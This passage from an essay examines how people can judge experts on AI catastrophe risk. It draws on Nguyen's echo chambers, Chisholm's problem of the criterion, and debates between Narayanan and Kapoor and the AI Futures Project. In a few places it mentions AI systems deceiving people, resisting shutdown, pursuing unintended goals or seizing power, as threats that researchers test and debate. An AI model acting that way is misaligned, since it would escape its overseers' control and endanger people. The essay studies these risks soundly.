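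The agreement problem is that if you judge people by how often they agree with you, you can apparently never discover that someone is better than you, because you will count every disagreement as their mistake. Nguyen answers that you can also consider how the agreement came about. Suppose an adviser keeps giving you arguments you hadn't thought of, and after reflection you usually accept them and find your old opinions naive. You used your own judgment throughout, but you now have good reason to think the adviser's is better. A skeptic about AI risk could come to respect a concerned researcher in this way, or the other way round, long before they agreed about the risk.

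### The public license problem

Finding an expert for yourself doesn't settle a dispute with someone who has found a different one. To settle it, you would both have to accept the same method of identifying and ranking experts, which Nguyen calls a public license. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam, no test that could show whose moral judgment is faulty without first settling the moral questions.

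Nguyen considers this problem insurmountable on a cognitive island, a subject where people have to use their own judgment of the subject to assess experts. People with different judgment will choose different experts. Agreeing on who belongs to the profession doesn't help much, since libertarians and progressives may accept the same list of economists and still disagree about which to trust. A group of like-minded people can license its own experts, but outsiders don't have to accept the license.

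In the terms used earlier, a public license is a criterion that is neutral in acceptance, and the AI debate seems to lack one. Each side rejects the people the other would most naturally nominate as experts. Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts" on safety, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite side in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They would give no deference to the "self-styled AI safety community" on AI safety, and they describe its typical member as holding a highly contested and rather alarmist position.

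### How flawed judgment selects flawed advisers

An expert chosen by flawed judgment may make that judgment worse. Suppose that a field has two schools of advisers. Members of one are right about 70% of its yes-or-no questions, and members of the other about 30%, because they share a mistaken outlook. Two people who don't know this each compare the advisers' answers with their own and choose the school that agrees with them more often. They then adopt the majority opinion of three advisers from that school. If everyone's errors are independent within each school, the results are:

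| | Person who starts out right 60% of the time | Person who starts out right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the better school | 54% | 46% |
| Agreement with the worse school | 46% | 54% |
| School chosen | Better | Worse |
| Accuracy after taking advice | 78% | 22% |

Consulting experts has widened the gap between the two people's opinions from 20 percentage points to 56. Neither can tell which of them it has helped, because each found a school that agreed with them 54% of the time. If they choose again using their new opinions, each person's preferred school will agree with them 61% of the time, which will feel like confirmation.

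Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can arise without laziness, bad faith or a manipulative news channel. People who scrutinize unwelcome arguments too harshly can try to scrutinize welcome ones equally, but the 40% person has already held both schools to the same standard. Only a check that doesn't depend on that person's judgment of the subject could fix the problem, and a cognitive island has no such check.

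The philosopher Bert Baumgaertner has explored a radical remedy, in which people stop filtering their sources and let everyone influence them. In his computer models, this led to true beliefs only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise it spread the most stubbornly held beliefs, much as repeated averaging did when one side refused to move.

### Whether AI catastrophe is a cognitive island

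Outsiders can test much of what an expert on AI catastrophe needs to know. They can see whether an AI system writes a program that works, whether a security specialist's attempted break-in succeeds, and how accurate a forecaster's past predictions were. Someone choosing experts can use such tests to identify experts in machine learning, security and forecasting. But to estimate the risk of catastrophe, these people must also judge what future systems would do if they had a chance to take power, and whether anyone could stop them. No outsider can test that judgment before the answer matters.

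Experts on AI catastrophe are also hard to calibrate indirectly, because success in a testable field is evidence only for the fields it relies on. Working reactors are evidence for particle physics because they would probably fail if the physics were badly wrong. Machine learning doesn't rely on estimates of AI catastrophe, even though those estimates rely on it, so today's chatbots would work equally well whether the risk was 20% or 0.12%.

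A working chatbot is some evidence that Christiano, whose work on human feedback went into training it, understands how to make AI systems do what people want. The same chatbot also depends on LeCun's neural-network research, so he has a similar claim to expertise. Their work is a reason to trust both men about present systems, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either man's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

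People who are right about the technology can also be wrong about its consequences. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This is a single case, chosen by people who disagree with him, and being wrong about social effects doesn't imply being wrong about extinction. But it does show that someone who is reliable on one part of the subject may not be reliable on another.

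Much of the disagreement might depend on the untested part. In the invented example used earlier, the concerned person put fast progress at 80% and the skeptic put it at 30%. If tests of AI progress persuaded the skeptic to accept 80%, the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.32%, and the concerned person's 20% would still be more than sixty times as high.

AI catastrophe is therefore probably closer to a swamp than to a perfect island. Researchers can test whether present systems deceive people or resist being shut down, and some findings would shift the views of even the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project. But people would need some judgment about the subject to decide how well a laboratory result applies to a more capable system.

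### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have long known a more general version of this difficulty. To sort good apples from bad, we need to know the marks of a good apple, but to check those marks, we seem to need some apples we already know are good. Roderick Chisholm discussed this example in his 1973 lecture *The Problem of the Criterion*. He thought the same was true of knowledge, since we need a criterion to tell which beliefs count as knowledge and examples of knowledge to check the criterion.

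Chisholm saw three ways to respond. A particularist starts from clear cases and works out a criterion from them, a methodist starts from a criterion and applies it to cases, and a skeptic concludes that we can't do either. All three have appeared in the dispute over AI experts. Yudkowsky, in his "correct contrarian cluster" approach, starts from positions he considers settled and looks for people who hold them. Users of Cooke's scoring method start from a rule and accept whomever it selects. Someone who rejects every estimate because nobody can certify the estimators takes the skeptic's position.

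Chisholm was a particularist. He was more certain that he knew many ordinary things than he was of any theory of knowledge, though he admitted that starting there begged the question against the other two positions. Clear cases are harder for an aggregator to find. Almost everybody agrees that they have hands, but if an aggregator who is concerned about AI risk names Christiano as a clear case of good judgment about it, someone skeptical of that risk will name LeCun instead.

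William Alston examined a related problem in his 1986 paper *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose you try to show that your eyesight is reliable by listing occasions when you saw something and it was there. You know it was there because you looked or touched it, so the argument relies on your senses to support your senses. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses really are reliable. He also doubted we could defend our basic sources of belief without this kind of circularity, and thought it reasonable to keep using the well-established ones.

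Even if some circularity is unavoidable everywhere, it is a particular problem in the case of AI. People have no real alternative to their senses, and both camps rely on them. But the camps have competing ways of judging AI risk, and each can support its own by pointing out that the people who use it reach sensible conclusions. Alston's defense would help whichever camp happened to be reliable, but an outsider couldn't use it to tell which one that was. We can also catch errors of eyesight by looking again, as when a stick that seemed bent in water turns out to be straight, but someone who badly misjudges AI catastrophe may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

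The AI case is easier than the general one in another respect. A person who doubts all the senses has nothing left to check them with, but both camps accept arithmetic, ordinary observation and most scientific methods. The circularity is limited to the points they dispute, so evidence from outside the dispute could break it. However, little of this evidence bears on the steps where they disagree most.

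### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, bases advice to governments on doubts like these. It describes three ways a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic: citing how often similar events have happened, calculating from a trusted model, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

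Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past frequencies because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate using physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

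That leaves the forecasters' judgment, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the domain experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%. According to the essay, the reasons they gave were much the same speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might cool the planet to help its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

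The essay also argues that no track record could reveal who overestimates rare events. Its example has two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under a common logarithmic scoring rule.

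This figure depends heavily on the test's design. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect both in the same way on most of them, and about 140,000 questions would be enough. If the true probabilities were all spread evenly below 1%, where the two forecasters disagree, about 1,400 would be enough. The essay's conclusion that such errors are "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong, although finding 1,400 rare events that both camps considered relevantly similar to AI catastrophe would still be very hard.

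The political part of the argument doesn't depend on these calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Companies and other private decision-makers may use forecasts if they find them helpful, but a government that restricts AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose out. In effect, experts would need something like a public license before their estimates could justify coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case.

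The authors don't fully apply their own argument. They say that anyone who gives the estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that people trained in forecasting did better than domain experts. Yet they also say that a good record on elections wouldn't make a forecaster credible about aliens landing on Earth, and that AI catastrophe is similarly unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. If so, the superforecasters' record gives little reason to prefer their low figure.

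### Their current position

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), but their later work focuses more on what governments should do instead. They favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Knight Institute, they accept that precautionary restrictions may sometimes be warranted but say they need a stronger justification. They describe American export controls on chips as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

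By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also took rapid AI progress seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. This doesn't contradict the 2024 argument that there are no grounds for putting a number on the risk, because that argument didn't assume AI would improve slowly.

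### Deciding without certified experts

Governments often act on risks that nobody can calculate. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, gives climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as examples. He also argues that AI catastrophe has precedents, because its components do. AI systems already outplay people at chess and Go, some have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. These precedents make each step easier to imagine, but Tokson doesn't explain how to turn them into probabilities, and a skeptic could accept all of them and still put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%.

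Tokson, a law professor, recommends that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule reduces the need for precise estimates, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is nontrivial, and Tokson relies on a survey of AI experts for that judgment. Someone also has to decide which worst cases are realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government relying on restrictions will neglect its other defenses and suffer more when the restrictions fail. A person who finds that scenario more plausible than an AI takeover could follow Tokson's rule and oppose restrictions.

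The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Kokotajlo and expects very fast AI progress, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply objects that forecasters also disagree about more familiar dangers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. This gives the objection only limited support, because the upper figure is 2.5 times the lower one, while for the domain experts on AI extinction it was 48 times.

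The AI Futures Project's stronger objection is that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety. The group recalls the debate in early March 2020 over whether the new coronavirus would spread around the world. Some people extrapolated from its rapid growth, while others thought the worst scenarios needed too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof turned out to be a mistake. The group recognizes that this one case doesn't show that worriers are usually right, and uses it only to argue that doubt about an estimate isn't evidence for a low one.

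Ignoring every estimate also favors one side. Suppose a government would adopt a costly safety measure if the risk exceeded 2%, but decides that no estimate is good enough to use. It might then leave AI companies alone, as it would have if it had trusted the skeptics, or ban new systems until someone proves them safe, as it would have if it had trusted the concerned. The outcome depends on the government's default, so the government has to justify that default.

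Narayanan and Kapoor justify their position by appealing to freedom. Someone worried about AI could use the same principle to argue that companies shouldn't expose everyone to a risk of death on the basis of controversial beliefs about safety. Each argument puts the burden of proof on the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. The question seems fair, since their claim is a judgment about the risk even though it doesn't include a number.

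Officials who can't find a certified expert can still learn from people who have part of the relevant expertise. A government could employ specialists in machine learning, security and emergency planning, who would judge each other on the questions their fields share and rely on each other for the rest. They might notice, as in Nguyen's example of the adviser, that one colleague keeps raising objections the others come to accept. This could improve the government's own judgment, but it wouldn't oblige a citizen who disagreed to accept that judgment. And if one minister had chosen all the specialists for their good sense about AI, they could form a runaway echo chamber.

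Some policies are worth adopting under either side's estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and stronger cyber defenses for hospitals and power grids. The AI Futures Project says it shares their support for transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The two groups still disagree about what to do when safety measures conflict with other goals, for example, whether to restrict a system that would help millions of people but might be dangerous. A government facing that choice must rely on someone's judgment of the risk, even if no one states it as a probability.
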